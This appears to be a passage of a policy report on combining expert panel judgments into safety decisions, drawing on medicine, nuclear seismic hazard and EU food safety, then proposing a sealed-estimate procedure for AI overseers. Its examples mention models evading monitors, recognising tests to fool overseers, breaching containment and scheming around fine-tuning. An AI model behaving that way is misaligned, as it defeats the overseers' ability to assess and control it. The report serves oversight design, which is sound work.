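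AI models can also help overseers decide where to spend experts' time. In a risk model with hundreds of quantities, experts could start with those for which AI models from different companies give the most divergent estimates, such as the number of attackers. They would still need to spot-check the rest, because the AI models may all give similar but wrong estimates.

Overseers can't always send confidential evidence to an AI company, least of all to a competitor of the one they are assessing. They could run an open-weight model on their own computers instead. Two such models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the frontier models in Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark tests. However, both models were released after the benchmarks, and their training data may have included some of the scores.

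## How do other fields turn panel judgments into safety decisions?

A safety decision depends on the costs of acting and not acting as well as on a panel's estimate of the risk, whether the panel is made up of people or AI models. Suppose engineers estimate a 2% chance that a damaged bridge will collapse this year. Closing it would cost $5 million, and a collapse would cost $500 million. On those figures alone, the city should close the bridge, because closing is worthwhile whenever the chance of collapse is above 5/500, or 1%. If a collapse would cost $200 million, the threshold rises to 2.5% and the city should keep the bridge open. The engineers' estimate is the same in both cases, and they can't work out from their knowledge of steel how much a city should pay to avoid a death.

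Somebody else may therefore have to set the threshold. Somebody also has to decide what to do if the engineers' estimates range from 0.5% to 10%, and somebody has to be accountable if the bridge falls. Medicine, nuclear regulation and food safety have long settled these matters in different ways.

### A fixed rule for medical procedures

Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed their appropriateness method in the mid-1980s to measure how often doctors perform procedures on patients who don't need them, and how often patients who need a procedure go without. Clinical trials rarely cover every kind of patient a doctor sees, so a panel of experts has to extrapolate from existing trials.

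*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how a panel rates a medical procedure. Researchers first review the medical literature and write a list of scenarios, each describing a type of patient by symptoms, history and test results. The lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios for gallbladder removal to over 3,000 for cataract surgery. A panel of 7 to 15 experts, traditionally nine, then rates the procedure for each scenario from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the expected benefits greatly outweigh the harms). A 5 means either that harms and benefits are about equal or that the panelist can't judge.

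As in other modified Delphi studies, panelists rate individually before and after discussion at a moderated meeting, which here lasts a day or two. Nobody has to agree, because a fixed rule then sorts each scenario into one of three categories:

- **Appropriate:** the median is 7 to 9, without disagreement.
- **Inappropriate:** the median is 1 to 3, without disagreement.
- **Uncertain:** the median is 4 to 6, or the panel disagrees, whatever the median.

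In a panel of nine, "disagreement" means that at least three people gave a rating of 1 to 3 and at least three gave 7 to 9. In a panel of 14 to 16, it means that at least five people gave ratings in each of those ranges.

In an invented example, a panel of nine rates an operation for back pain. The first-round scenario doesn't say whether the patient has tried medication. At the meeting, the panelists discover that they had imagined different patients, so they split the scenario in two and rate both.

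| Scenario | Ratings in order | Median | Ratings of 1–3 | Ratings of 7–9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round: severe pain | 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 3 | 5 | Uncertain |
| Second round: medication has failed | 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 1 | 6 | Appropriate |
| Second round: medication not tried | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 | Inappropriate |

A rule that used only the median would have rated the operation appropriate, because the first-round median was 7. Because three panelists were strongly opposed, the result was "uncertain", which gave the moderator a reason to ask what they had in mind. The disagreement turned out to come from the wording. A real clinical dispute would probably have persisted through the second round and kept the scenario "uncertain".

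Near the boundary, a single rating can change the result. If one of the first-round 3s had been a 4, only two panelists would have counted as opposed, and the rule would have classified the operation as appropriate. Researchers in Madrid developed a smoother measure, which indicates disagreement when the gap between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings exceeds a limit. The limit is 2.35 plus 1.5 times the distance between the midpoint of those percentiles and 5, the middle of the scale. In the first row of the table, the percentiles are 3.8 and 7.6, so the gap of 3.8 exceeds the limit of 3.4, and this measure also indicates disagreement.

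The two measures can give different answers when a large minority dissents. In an example from Fitch and colleagues, eight of 12 panelists rate a procedure 1 to 3 and the other four rate it 7 or 8. Under the older definition, the procedure is classified as "uncertain". Under the newer one, there is no disagreement, so the procedure is classified as inappropriate over the objections of a third of the panel. They find the newer measure more logical, but the older one has an advantage for safety decisions because a large majority alone can't remove the dissenters' influence.

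Other researchers have made the rule stricter. *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations* describes how a 14-member panel of patients, researchers, ethicists, industry representatives and a regulator rated advice on obtaining informed consent in clinical studies. A recommendation counted as appropriate only if the panel positively agreed. For a panel of nine, that would mean at most two ratings outside the 7-to-9 range. The second row of the table would be uncertain under this rule, because three of its ratings are outside that range. After the first round, 34 of the 53 recommendations were appropriate and 19 were uncertain. Panelists could also answer "don't know", and the researchers counted only those who gave a rating.

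### What the medical rule leaves open

The rule covers how to treat disagreement, but not what a doctor should do when the answer is "uncertain". Fitch and colleagues suggest that new clinical trials would be most valuable for these scenarios. They also stress that even a clear result is only a recommendation. The panelists have in mind an average patient, physician and hospital, and the actual doctor and patient, who have to live with the choice, may have good reasons to choose differently.

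The panel does set part of the threshold. A procedure is appropriate if its benefits exceed its harms by enough to make it worth doing, and each panelist judges how much is enough. They must ignore cost, which patients, insurers and policymakers can consider later. In a further round, panelists can judge whether the procedures rated appropriate are also necessary. This is a stricter standard, meaning that it would be wrong not to offer the procedure.

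Because panelists judge the margin themselves, the choice of panelists affects the outcome. Doctors who perform a procedure consistently rate it more favorably than doctors in related specialties do, and primary care doctors give the lowest ratings. Single-specialty panels also rate more scenarios as appropriate than mixed panels do. Fitch and colleagues therefore recommend mixed panels. That seems right, but no mix is neutral, and someone who wanted a procedure rated appropriate could make that more likely by adding two surgeons who perform it.

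Panelists have four to six weeks for the first round and can rate 150 to 200 scenarios an hour once they are used to the format. Most of the work comes before the ratings, since a new literature review takes at least six months of effort.

### Earthquakes and the range of defensible views

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needs to know how strongly the ground could shake at each nuclear plant. Severe earthquakes are too rare for local records to settle this. In the 1980s, two major studies estimated the hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and their average results differed significantly. The judgments of individual experts within each study also differed significantly.

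The NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better way to use experts. The committee deliberated for four years, and the NRC published the committee's guidelines in 1997. The current version is the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

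SSHAC studies give people distinct roles:

- **Resource experts** present data, including its limitations, without taking sides.
- **Proponents** argue for a particular model and defend it under questioning.
- **Evaluators** judge the quality and relevance of all the data and models.
- **Integrators**, normally the same people as the evaluators, build a model that represents the views they found defensible.
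- **Peer reviewers** follow the study from start to finish and check both its technical basis and its procedure.

A scientist may switch roles if everyone present knows about it. For instance, an evaluator can argue for their own published model during one session and then go back to being impartial. According to the NRC, some scientists who did this revealed weaknesses in their own models or even proposed that the team not use them.

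The integrators aim to represent "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the uncertainty around it, and the range is the outer limits of that uncertainty. They usually do this with a logic tree, a diagram that branches wherever experts could defend more than one answer, with a weight on each branch.

Suppose the team finds two defensible models of a nearby fault. According to the first, dangerous shaking has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring each year, and according to the second, the chance is 1 in 10,000. The team gives the first model a weight of two-thirds and the second a weight of one-third. The average yearly chance is then

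(2/3 × 1/100,000) + (1/3 × 1/10,000) = 4/100,000,

or 1 in 25,000. The less favored model has made the estimate four times as high as it would be under the first model alone.

The weights are supposed to reflect the evidence for each model, not the number of its supporters. If the integrators consider a view indefensible, they should leave it out and explain why. The NRC warns them against giving such views a tiny weight just to appear inclusive.

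This gives the integrators a lot of power over dissenters, and the peer reviewers are the main check on it. The reviewers have to decide whether the team considered the full range of data and models and justified its choices, but they don't have to agree with the weights. A study isn't complete until they have written a closure letter with their conclusions.

The reviewers' independence has limits. The company that wants to build or operate the plant typically pays for the study and appoints its project manager, who helps choose the reviewers. The guidelines require reviewers to serve as individuals and not as representatives of their employers, but the sponsor still influences who gets invited.

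### Levels of study and how they changed

Companies can choose among four levels of SSHAC study, depending on how dangerous the facility is, how contested the science is, and how much time and money they have. The NRC recommends that they involve the regulator in the choice.

| Level | Who makes the assessment | Peer reviewers | Contact with outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A team of about two | About two | Little or none |
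| 2 | A small team | Two or more | Individual conversations |
| 3 | Teams of five or more, each producing one logic tree | About four to seven | Formal workshops |
| 4 | Separate experts or small teams, each producing its own logic tree | About four to seven | Formal workshops |

At Level 4, a facilitator combines the separate logic trees, usually with equal weights. The 1997 guidelines concentrated on this level. As companies gained experience, many came to prefer Level 3, where a single team debates and agrees on one tree, because it is easier to organize and the NRC considers it equally reliable. In 2012 the NRC published detailed guidance for Level 3. The 2018 version added a procedure for deciding when an old study needs updating. It also added minimum requirements for Levels 1 and 2, because people had been applying the SSHAC label to studies that didn't qualify for it.

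The process also moved away from simply collecting experts' opinions. Organizers of a classical elicitation assume that experts already know enough to answer, while organizers of a SSHAC study expect them to learn as it proceeds. In a Level 3 study, the first workshop covers the available data, proponents debate their models at the second, and peer reviewers question the team about its preliminary model at the third.

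The guidelines are also meant to keep the experts from working backward from the decision. A company may already have chosen a reactor designed for a certain strength of shaking, and experts who know that number could drift toward predicting shaking that the reactor can withstand. The NRC therefore suggests showing early results only in relative terms, for example by dividing every value by that of a reference case. The experts can then see which assumptions matter most without knowing whether the plant would pass.

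The regulator still makes the decision. It can accept a study, accept it with exceptions or reject it, and following the guidelines doesn't guarantee approval. The NRC's staff can watch the workshops and ask questions at the end of each day, but they don't take part in the technical discussions.

The US response to the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan showed how the stages fit together. In 2012 the NRC told every operating US plant to reassess its earthquake hazard, and all of them now have a Level 3 study. Site-specific studies of earthquake sources near the Diablo Canyon plant in California and the Palo Verde plant in Arizona were ready in 2015. The NRC screened plants by comparing each new estimate with the shaking the plant was designed for. Plants that didn't pass needed a fuller risk evaluation rather than an automatic shutdown, and the NRC would use that evaluation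 to decide whether to demand changes.

### Food safety and the division of labor

The European Union established the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002, after crises of confidence in food safety. According to Lund University, EFSA answers scientific questions from decision-makers in Brussels and the member states. Under its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), EFSA assesses the risks, and officials called risk managers decide which foods or chemicals to allow.

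The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) defines the problem before choosing the experts and the method, according to AgroPages' *EFSA Publishes Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2014). It divides this work among three groups. A working group of scientists turns the policy question into quantities that experts can estimate. A steering group selects the experts and the method, which could be Delphi, SHELF or Cooke's model. An elicitation group runs the sessions. Food scientists may not have the skills to run a panel, so EFSA commissioned Hart, O'Hagan and colleagues to develop a course for the people in charge, described in *Training Course on Steering an Expert Knowledge Elicitation*.

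The experts give their answers as probability distributions. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, 2024) describes the process as systematic, documented and reviewable, so an outsider should be able to check how the organizers reached the result. EFSA's 2016 draft guidance on uncertainty applied a similar standard to all of the agency's scientific work. Assessors must state which sources of uncertainty they found, what range of outcomes is possible and how probable those outcomes are.

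A probability distribution lets a risk manager apply a threshold that the experts never saw. Suppose a panel estimates how many shipments of imported plants will carry a certain pest next year, and its distribution gives a 10% chance of more than 50. A minister who tolerates up to a 5% chance of that many would restrict imports, and one who tolerates up to 20% would not. Both can use the same report, and voters can hold the minister responsible if the choice turns out badly.

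In practice, the separation can't be complete, because whoever frames the question has to decide which harms are worth estimating. If the working group asks only about infected shipments, the minister will learn nothing about the damage to wild plants. Risk managers should therefore check the question before the panel starts, even if they take no part in answering it.

### What happens to a minority

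The RAND/UCLA method protects dissenters by counting them, so three of nine panelists can prevent a clear verdict without giving reasons. A single panelist can't, even if only that panelist knows about a fatal side effect. A SSHAC study instead weighs the evidence, so one expert with strong evidence could change the result substantially, while three with weak evidence might have no effect. This makes better use of evidence, but dissenters depend more on the judgment and honesty of the people assigning the weights.

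How EFSA handles dissent depends on the elicitation method. SHELF asks the experts to agree on one distribution, whereas Cooke's model could give almost no weight to a dissenter who answered test questions poorly. With either method, the risk manager may receive a single wide distribution, which could mean that every expert is unsure or that two confident camps disagree. In medicine, a rating of "uncertain" is ambiguous in the same way, since nine ratings of 5 and an even split between 1s and 9s both produce it. The decision-maker can tell only from the individual judgments whether to seek new research or find out why the camps disagree.

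The fields also differ in how long their panels take. A medical panel can finish within a year even if it needs a new literature review, while a large SSHAC study can take several years. An EFSA panel's timeline depends on its elicitation method. Slow methods suit hazards that hardly change, such as earthquakes. Even so, the NRC regards each SSHAC study as a snapshot that new data may overturn. Fitch and colleagues similarly warn that medical ratings become obsolete as techniques improve.

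### Would a different panel reach the same decision?

A decision is partly arbitrary if it depends on who happened to be on the panel, no matter how careful the procedure was. Researchers have tested whether panel membership changes the result most thoroughly in medicine, by giving the same questions to several panels.

The best-known test of whether separate panels agree is *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse* (1998). In it, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues examined operations to restore blood flow to the heart and hysterectomies (removal of the womb). For each procedure, they randomly assigned experts nominated by medical societies to three panels, which rated the same scenarios independently. Fitch and colleagues report that agreement among the heart panels was good on which operations were appropriate and excellent on which were necessary. Agreement among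 the hysterectomy panels was "less than adequate", though comparable to that of other methods.

Fitch and colleagues suspect that the difference arose because the evidence was much stronger for heart operations. If so, panels are least consistent where trials are scarce, which is where doctors most need panels. Two procedures aren't enough to establish that, and two of the people who wrote the manual also worked on the study. But the explanation makes sense, because experts who can't rely on trials have to rely more on their own experience, which varies.

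An online experiment had less encouraging results. *Conducting Online Expert panels* describes four panels whose members were chosen by stratified random sampling. Each panel decided which of 11 features were important to the definition of continuous quality improvement, a way of managing health care. All four reached the same verdict on only five features. On another five, three panels said the feature was important and one didn't.

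Researchers often summarize such results with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if panels agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. For two panels,

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two panels agree on 70% of scenarios, and each calls 60% of them appropriate and the rest inappropriate. By chance alone they would agree on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.38, so 70% agreement is weaker than it sounds. The four online panels had a kappa of 0.36, which researchers conventionally call "fair". *Engaging Patients and Caregivers Managing Rare Diseases to Improve the Methods* reports that the repeatability of both online and in-person panels is rarely better than "moderate" (a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60).

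On the other hand, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012) reviewed studies of the RAND/UCLA method and concluded that it was good enough for measuring the overuse and underuse of surgery. These findings are compatible. A hospital estimating roughly how many of its operations are unnecessary can tolerate mistakes about individual scenarios if they mostly cancel out, but a regulator deciding about one reactor or one AI system can't rely on mistakes cancelling out.

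Some disagreements between panels also have little practical effect, because they concern patients who don't appear in practice. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels*, three panels rated 2,894 scenarios, but the researchers needed only 259 of them to classify 1,020 patients.

Panels can also contradict themselves, for example by approving an operation for one patient and rejecting it for another who needs it more. *The consistency of panelists' appropriateness ratings* examined ratings of rectal cancer treatments. For decisions made before surgery, the average share of inconsistent ratings fell from 5.62% to 2.25% after the panel met. In the second round, panelists rated scenarios printed on the same page without any inconsistencies, so organizers can avoid many inconsistencies by putting related questions on the same page.

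Correcting inconsistencies afterward is riskier. A Spanish panel on heart operations met again to discuss 90 possible inconsistencies among about 2,000 scenarios. The panelists unanimously changed some results, almost always in favor of operating. They may have been right, but someone outside the panel should check corrections that nearly all go in one direction.

### Were the decisions any better?

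Consistent panels could still be wrong. The best evidence that medical panels get things right comes from surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck, which can prevent strokes. When a panel rated this operation in 1984, only one randomized trial existed. Six more appeared over the next 14 years. According to Fitch and colleagues, the trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios, which accounted for about 30% of actual operations, and refuted none. The trials didn't test the ratings that covered the other 70% of operations.

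A second study followed patients who needed a heart operation according to a panel's criteria. Those who had the operation were less likely to die than those who didn't, after adjustment for other differences. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random, and some may have gone without surgery because they were too frail in ways the records didn't show.

The evidence for SSHAC is much weaker. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the full range of defensible views, and that its comparison of the four levels is subjective and based on experience. It bases its confidence on the procedure and the peer reviewers' approval. SSHAC reports must contain enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the calculations, but this doesn't show that a second team would have chosen the same models and weights. The direct test would be to give the same site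 to two independent teams. The two studies in the 1980s came close to doing that by accident, and their conflicting results led to the creation of SSHAC.

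## How could several overseers reach a joint verdict on one AI system?

Four overseers could reach a joint verdict by agreeing on the question, the limit and the decision rule before anyone gives an estimate. They would then estimate twice in private, exchanging evidence between the two rounds. The procedure proposed below combines the private rounds of Delphi and IDEA, the fixed rule of the RAND/UCLA method and the written justifications of a SSHAC study. Researchers have tested some of these parts, but apparently not all of them together.

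### A proposed procedure

Suppose a company wants to let a new model work on its internal computers with little supervision. Overseers A, B, C and D have each examined part of the system. A facilitator whom the company neither chose nor pays leads them through six steps.

1. Define one harm, one period and one set of safeguards. For example: "What is the chance that, during its first six months of internal use, this model evades its monitors for more than a day and a later audit finds out, if the company keeps the safeguards on the attached list?"
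2. Fix the limit and the decision rule. The official or board that will have to answer for the decision sets the limit, here 5%. Everyone learns how the facilitator will combine the estimates before any estimates exist.
3. Seal the first estimates. By the same hour, each overseer sends the facilitator a probability, its reasons and a list of the evidence it has seen.
4. Exchange evidence and reasons. The facilitator releases all four estimates at once, without names. Each overseer then says what it knows that the others may not, even if the estimates agree.
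5. Revise in private. Each overseer confirms or changes its estimate and explains why.
6. Publish both rounds, the reasons for any large change, and a dissent from any overseer that wants to write one.

If the company later removes a safeguard on the list, the verdict lapses, because the overseers estimated the risk of a different system.

Each probability should allow for the possibility that the argument behind it is wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) separates the risk a company claims for its system from confidence in the argument for that claim. Suppose overseer B is 95% sure that the company's argument is sound, and puts the risk at 1% if it is and 30% if it isn't. B should then report 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 2.5%. Reporting only the 1% would leave out more than half of B's estimate of the risk.

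### One outlier and three averages

The four sealed estimates are 1%, 2%, 3% and 20%, the last from D. The facilitator could combine them in three common ways.

| Method | Result | Result if D had said 40% | D's estimate at which the result reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.5% | 11.5% | 14% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.4% | 4.3% | About 55% |
| Median | 2.5% | 2.5% | None |

Only the mean exceeds the 5% limit, so anyone who could choose the method after seeing the estimates could choose the verdict. That is why step 2 comes before step 3.

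The mean is right for a government that thinks each overseer is equally likely to have the correct probability. D's 20% alone adds 5 points to the mean, so the mean could not fall below the limit even if the other three overseers all said zero. The median protects the panel from one careless or dishonest member, but it would be the same whether D's estimate was 4% or 40%.

The geometric mean of odds lies between the two here. For a yes-or-no event, it is equivalent to logarithmic pooling with equal weights. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who have assessed the same evidence. One advantage is that it doesn't matter whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. If a new test result triples each overseer's estimate of the odds of failure, the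 geometric mean gives the same result whether the overseers update their own estimates or the facilitator updates the pooled one. With the mean, updating before pooling gives 15.0% and updating afterward gives 17.3%.

The geometric mean also has a serious weakness, because a very low estimate can dominate it. If A had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the result would have fallen from 3.4% to 1.1%. If A had said zero, the result would have been zero whatever the others believed. A panel that uses this method has to agree in advance on a minimum estimate, such as 0.1%.

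The facilitator should find out whether D has evidence the others lack before applying any of these rules. The estimates after the exchange might look like one of these invented sets.

| What the exchange reveals | Final estimates | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D has seen the model evade monitors, and the others find this convincing | 6%, 8%, 10%, 18% | 10.5% | 9.7% | 9% |
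| D had misread the question | 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Nobody learns anything new | 1%, 2%, 3%, 20% | 6.5% | 3.4% | 2.5% |

In the first two cases, all three methods give the same verdict. The choice of method matters only when the exchange doesn't resolve the disagreement. The mean then seems the safest default, because the panel has no good reason to dismiss D. However, the mean is also the easiest of the three to manipulate.

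If the overseers had relied on entirely separate evidence, none of the three averages would be right. Suppose all four started at 3%. A's evidence then cut the odds to about a third of their starting value, B's cut them to about two-thirds, C's left them unchanged and D's multiplied them by 8. Someone who knew all this evidence would multiply the starting odds by all four factors and reach 5.1%. The same four final estimates would imply 15.8% if the shared starting estimate had been 2%, and 1.1% if it had been 5%. The facilitator could ask the overseers for their starting estimates, but real evidence partly overlaps, and the overseers have to discuss it to find out how much.

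### Should one objection be enough?

Overseers could also vote on whether the risk exceeds the limit. In the example, only D would object. A rule that lets any one overseer veto the system would block it, and a rule requiring three objections would allow it.

Suppose four overseers review an AI system and any one of them can veto it. Each catches a hazardous system 80% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The panel approves a hazardous system only if all four overseers miss the hazard, which happens 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of the time. But it also blocks a safe system 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of the time.

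| Objections needed to block | Hazardous systems allowed | Safe systems blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.16% | 34% |
| Two | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Three | 18% | 0.4% |

The best of these rules depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how common hazards are. If one system in 20 is hazardous, the veto is best when missing a hazard is more than about 216 times as bad as blocking a safe system. Requiring two objections is best when it is between about 6 and 216 times as bad, and requiring three is best when it is less than about 6 times as bad. A ratio above 216 is easy to imagine for a mistake that could kill thousands of people, but not for an incident that the company could contain in a week.

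Correlated errors take away most of the veto's advantage. Suppose one hazardous system in ten recognizes tests and fools all four overseers, while each overseer still catches 80% of hazards overall. The veto then misses about 10% of hazards, instead of the 0.16% it would miss if errors were independent. The rule that requires three objections misses about 16%, slightly less than with independent errors. A government that adopted the veto because of the 0.16% figure would underestimate the share of hazards it misses by a factor of more than 60.

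The rates could also change once overseers know the rule. An overseer with a veto has to defend every delay alone, so it may object less often than it would in a vote. A company could also argue that the whole panel is unreasonable by pointing to just one overly cautious member. A vote discards information in the estimates, since 0.1% and 4.9% both count as approval.

A compromise would let one objection trigger an investigation but not a final refusal. D's estimate of 20% would pause the decision for, say, two weeks, while the others examined D's evidence and the company ran any test that could settle the matter. The system would go ahead only if the final mean was below 5% and no more than one overseer still objected. On the figures above, a third of safe systems would be delayed, but far fewer would be refused.

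### How the EU's scientific panel votes

The European Union has set up a panel of 60 independent experts to help enforce its AI Act. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's voting rules. The panel needs a simple majority of its members, or 31 votes, to send the Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. It needs the support of only a third, or 20 members, to ask the Commission to demand information from a developer.

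artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and request measures from the developer.

It makes sense to require fewer votes to ask a question than to raise an alarm. Suppose each member has a 40% chance of recognizing a certain danger, independently of the others. At least 20 members would recognize it about 88% of the time, but 31 or more would do so less than 5% of the time. The panel would usually ask for information, and the answer might persuade the members who had missed the danger.

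Access rules make this harder. Only the member in charge of the task (the rapporteur) and the contributors, normally two, may see the documents the developer hands over. An alert based on those documents would need at least 28 votes from members who had not read them. Those members would have to trust their three colleagues, so a vote of 31 to 29 could reflect little more than how persuasive the rapporteur was.

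The panel's rules of procedure must also provide for voting by silence, in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects by a deadline. Members who are too busy to respond are therefore counted as agreeing. This is efficient for routine matters, but it would be a poor way to decide that a model is safe. The regulation doesn't require private estimates or probabilities, but it lets the panel add more specific procedures for alerts, so the members could decide to submit sealed estimates before each vote.

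The AI Office decides whether to act on an alert or close it, even if the alert is unanimous. It has two weeks to decide, starting from the day it considers the alert complete. This keeps the scientific warning separate from the regulatory decision, as nuclear and food regulators also try to do.

The European Commission appointed the panel's members only in June 2026. When the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which the companies lost control of models, some of the questions came from the panel, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. The Commission mentions no qualified alert in its account of the November meeting, so the majority rule may not have had a real test yet.

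Members serve in a personal capacity, but the panel still overlaps with other overseers. The European Commission lists Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, among the panel's 60 members. A government that treated the EU panel and Apollo Research as separate opinions on OpenAI would count some of the same judgment twice.

### Splitting the verdict into smaller claims

Overseers may find it easier to judge parts of an argument than a whole system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, for a claim such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Barrett and colleagues break such claims into smaller ones. In one invented example, a company claims that it could detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. This depends on the company detecting the attack within a day, revising the safety case, shutting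 the model down within a day of learning that it is no longer safe, and moving between these steps without delay.

Each part is a narrower question for the panel, and different overseers may have evidence on different parts. An overseer that has watched the company's emergency drills could estimate the chance of a shutdown within a day. It might still doubt that executives would turn off a profitable model, even if the drills went well.

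Small doubts about the parts of a safety case add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to be true. Being 95% confident in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If the overseers were 95% confident in each part, their confidence in the whole would be 0.95⁷, or about 70%. That calculation assumes the parts are independent. If they aren't, their confidence in the whole could be anywhere from 65% to 95%.

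Few panels could justify 99.3% confidence in a prediction about how executives will behave under pressure. Barrett and colleagues suggest that cases might be stronger if several different arguments supported the same claim, so that the claim would still have support if one argument failed.

They also tried a form of Delphi for estimating the parts. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played 40 expert roles, such as economist or policy analyst. After each round, the copies received a summary of everyone's answers. The rounds ended when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the simulated panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though some of the humans had access to months of more recent news.

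We can infer little about accuracy from that result. A forecaster who gave every event the same probability could be perfectly calibrated if that probability matched the share of events that happened, but the forecasts would be useless for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The simulated panel did give less extreme probabilities than the humans.

The panel then estimated how likely each of eight objections to a cyber safety case was to hold up. It gave 71% to the objection that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, 67% to the objection that developers have reasons not to shut a model down, and 19% to the objection that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Seven of the eight estimates were between 62% and 73%, so they hardly help a company decide which objection to address first.

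Over ten runs, each estimate varied by only 4 to 7 points. Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage, and it lets outsiders repeat the calculation. But copies of one model share its mistakes, so ten runs will repeat them. The weighting is also questionable, because it gave the most weight to simulated experts whose answers changed least between rounds. An expert who ignored good new evidence would gain influence, and the formula, taken literally, would give infinite weight to one whose answers never changed.

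Overseers could borrow the list of claims without the simulated panel. They could also act as the outside challengers that Barrett and colleagues recommend, who look for flaws in the company's argument. Barrett and colleagues describe a case in which outside reviewers of a missile defense system discovered that it was vulnerable to an accidental launch. A participant partly credited the reviewers' mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

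### Two more questions for each overseer

A single probability doesn't show how much an overseer knows. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, so at least one side in six has a star and up to four could. Someone who had to give a single probability might say one in three, based on the sides they had seen. Lohn calls the one-in-six figure Belief and the four-in-six figure Plausibility, and the gap between them is due to ignorance.

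For AI risk, this means splitting each judgment into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that the harm will occur, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first part divided by the sum of the first two. D's 20% could stand for 0.2, 0.8 and 0 if D has all the evidence it needs and finds the harm unlikely. It could also stand for 0.02, 0.08 and 0.9 if D has seen very little evidence, and the Plausibility of harm would then be 0.92. A government might accept the first 20% for a while, but it should respond to the second by demanding more access for D.

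Lohn therefore suggests asking experts for the probability, the strength of the evidence that the harm will occur, and the strength of the evidence that it won't. These extra questions would be particularly useful for overseers with unequal access. If A's 1% also turned out to come mostly from ignorance, three low estimates would be much less reassuring than they look.

The formulas for combining such answers are less convincing. In Lohn's example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both assign the remaining probability to ignorance, the standard rules give a combined Belief of 32%. If both assign it to no catastrophe, one popular rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's figure, because it starts from even odds and treats the two experts as separate evidence against the catastrophe. A different rule gives 3% for Belief and 32% for Plausibility.

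Lohn acknowledges that the methods can produce paradoxical results and that analysts have more practice with ordinary probabilities. A panel could therefore publish the answers to the two extra questions next to each probability without using those answers in the calculation.

### Known faces and institutional interests

Four well-known institutions can't stay anonymous to each other for long. Each overseer recognizes its own estimate, which leaves six ways to match the other three names to the other three estimates. A comment that reveals who gave one of those estimates reduces the six to two, and a second such comment identifies the remaining overseers.

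The sealed first round works without anonymity because no overseer can defer to an estimate it hasn't seen. Overseers that don't trust the facilitator could each publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their sealed file, which would later prove that nobody had altered it. The second round protects overseers less, because if B changes its estimate from 2% to 6% after hearing D, the others may guess that B was the one who changed. The written reasons in step 5 at least make it harder for an overseer to give in to a powerful colleague without explaining why.

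Strategic reporting is a bigger problem. Suppose D believes the risk is 8%, but its leaders want a delay. If D reports 8%, the mean is 3.5% and the system passes. If D reports 20%, the mean is 6.5% and the system fails. An overseer that hopes for more contracts from the company is tempted to understate the risk instead. If D believed the risk was 20% but reported 10%, the mean would be only 4%.

Scoring the overseers' accuracy would hardly deter them from exaggerating. The Brier score rewards honesty on average, but an overseer that believes 8% and says 20% expects to lose only 0.12², or 0.0144 points, and the loss comes only once the outcome is known. Taking the median estimate would stop a lone exaggerator but not two who cooperate, since estimates of 1%, 2%, 40% and 40% have a median of 21%.

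A better protection is to make exaggeration less useful. If an unusually high or low estimate prompts a check of the evidence behind it, an overseer who has none gains at most a short delay and may be embarrassed. The facilitator should also ask all four overseers about their funding, contracts and future plans before the first round. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors already include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and resolving disputes.

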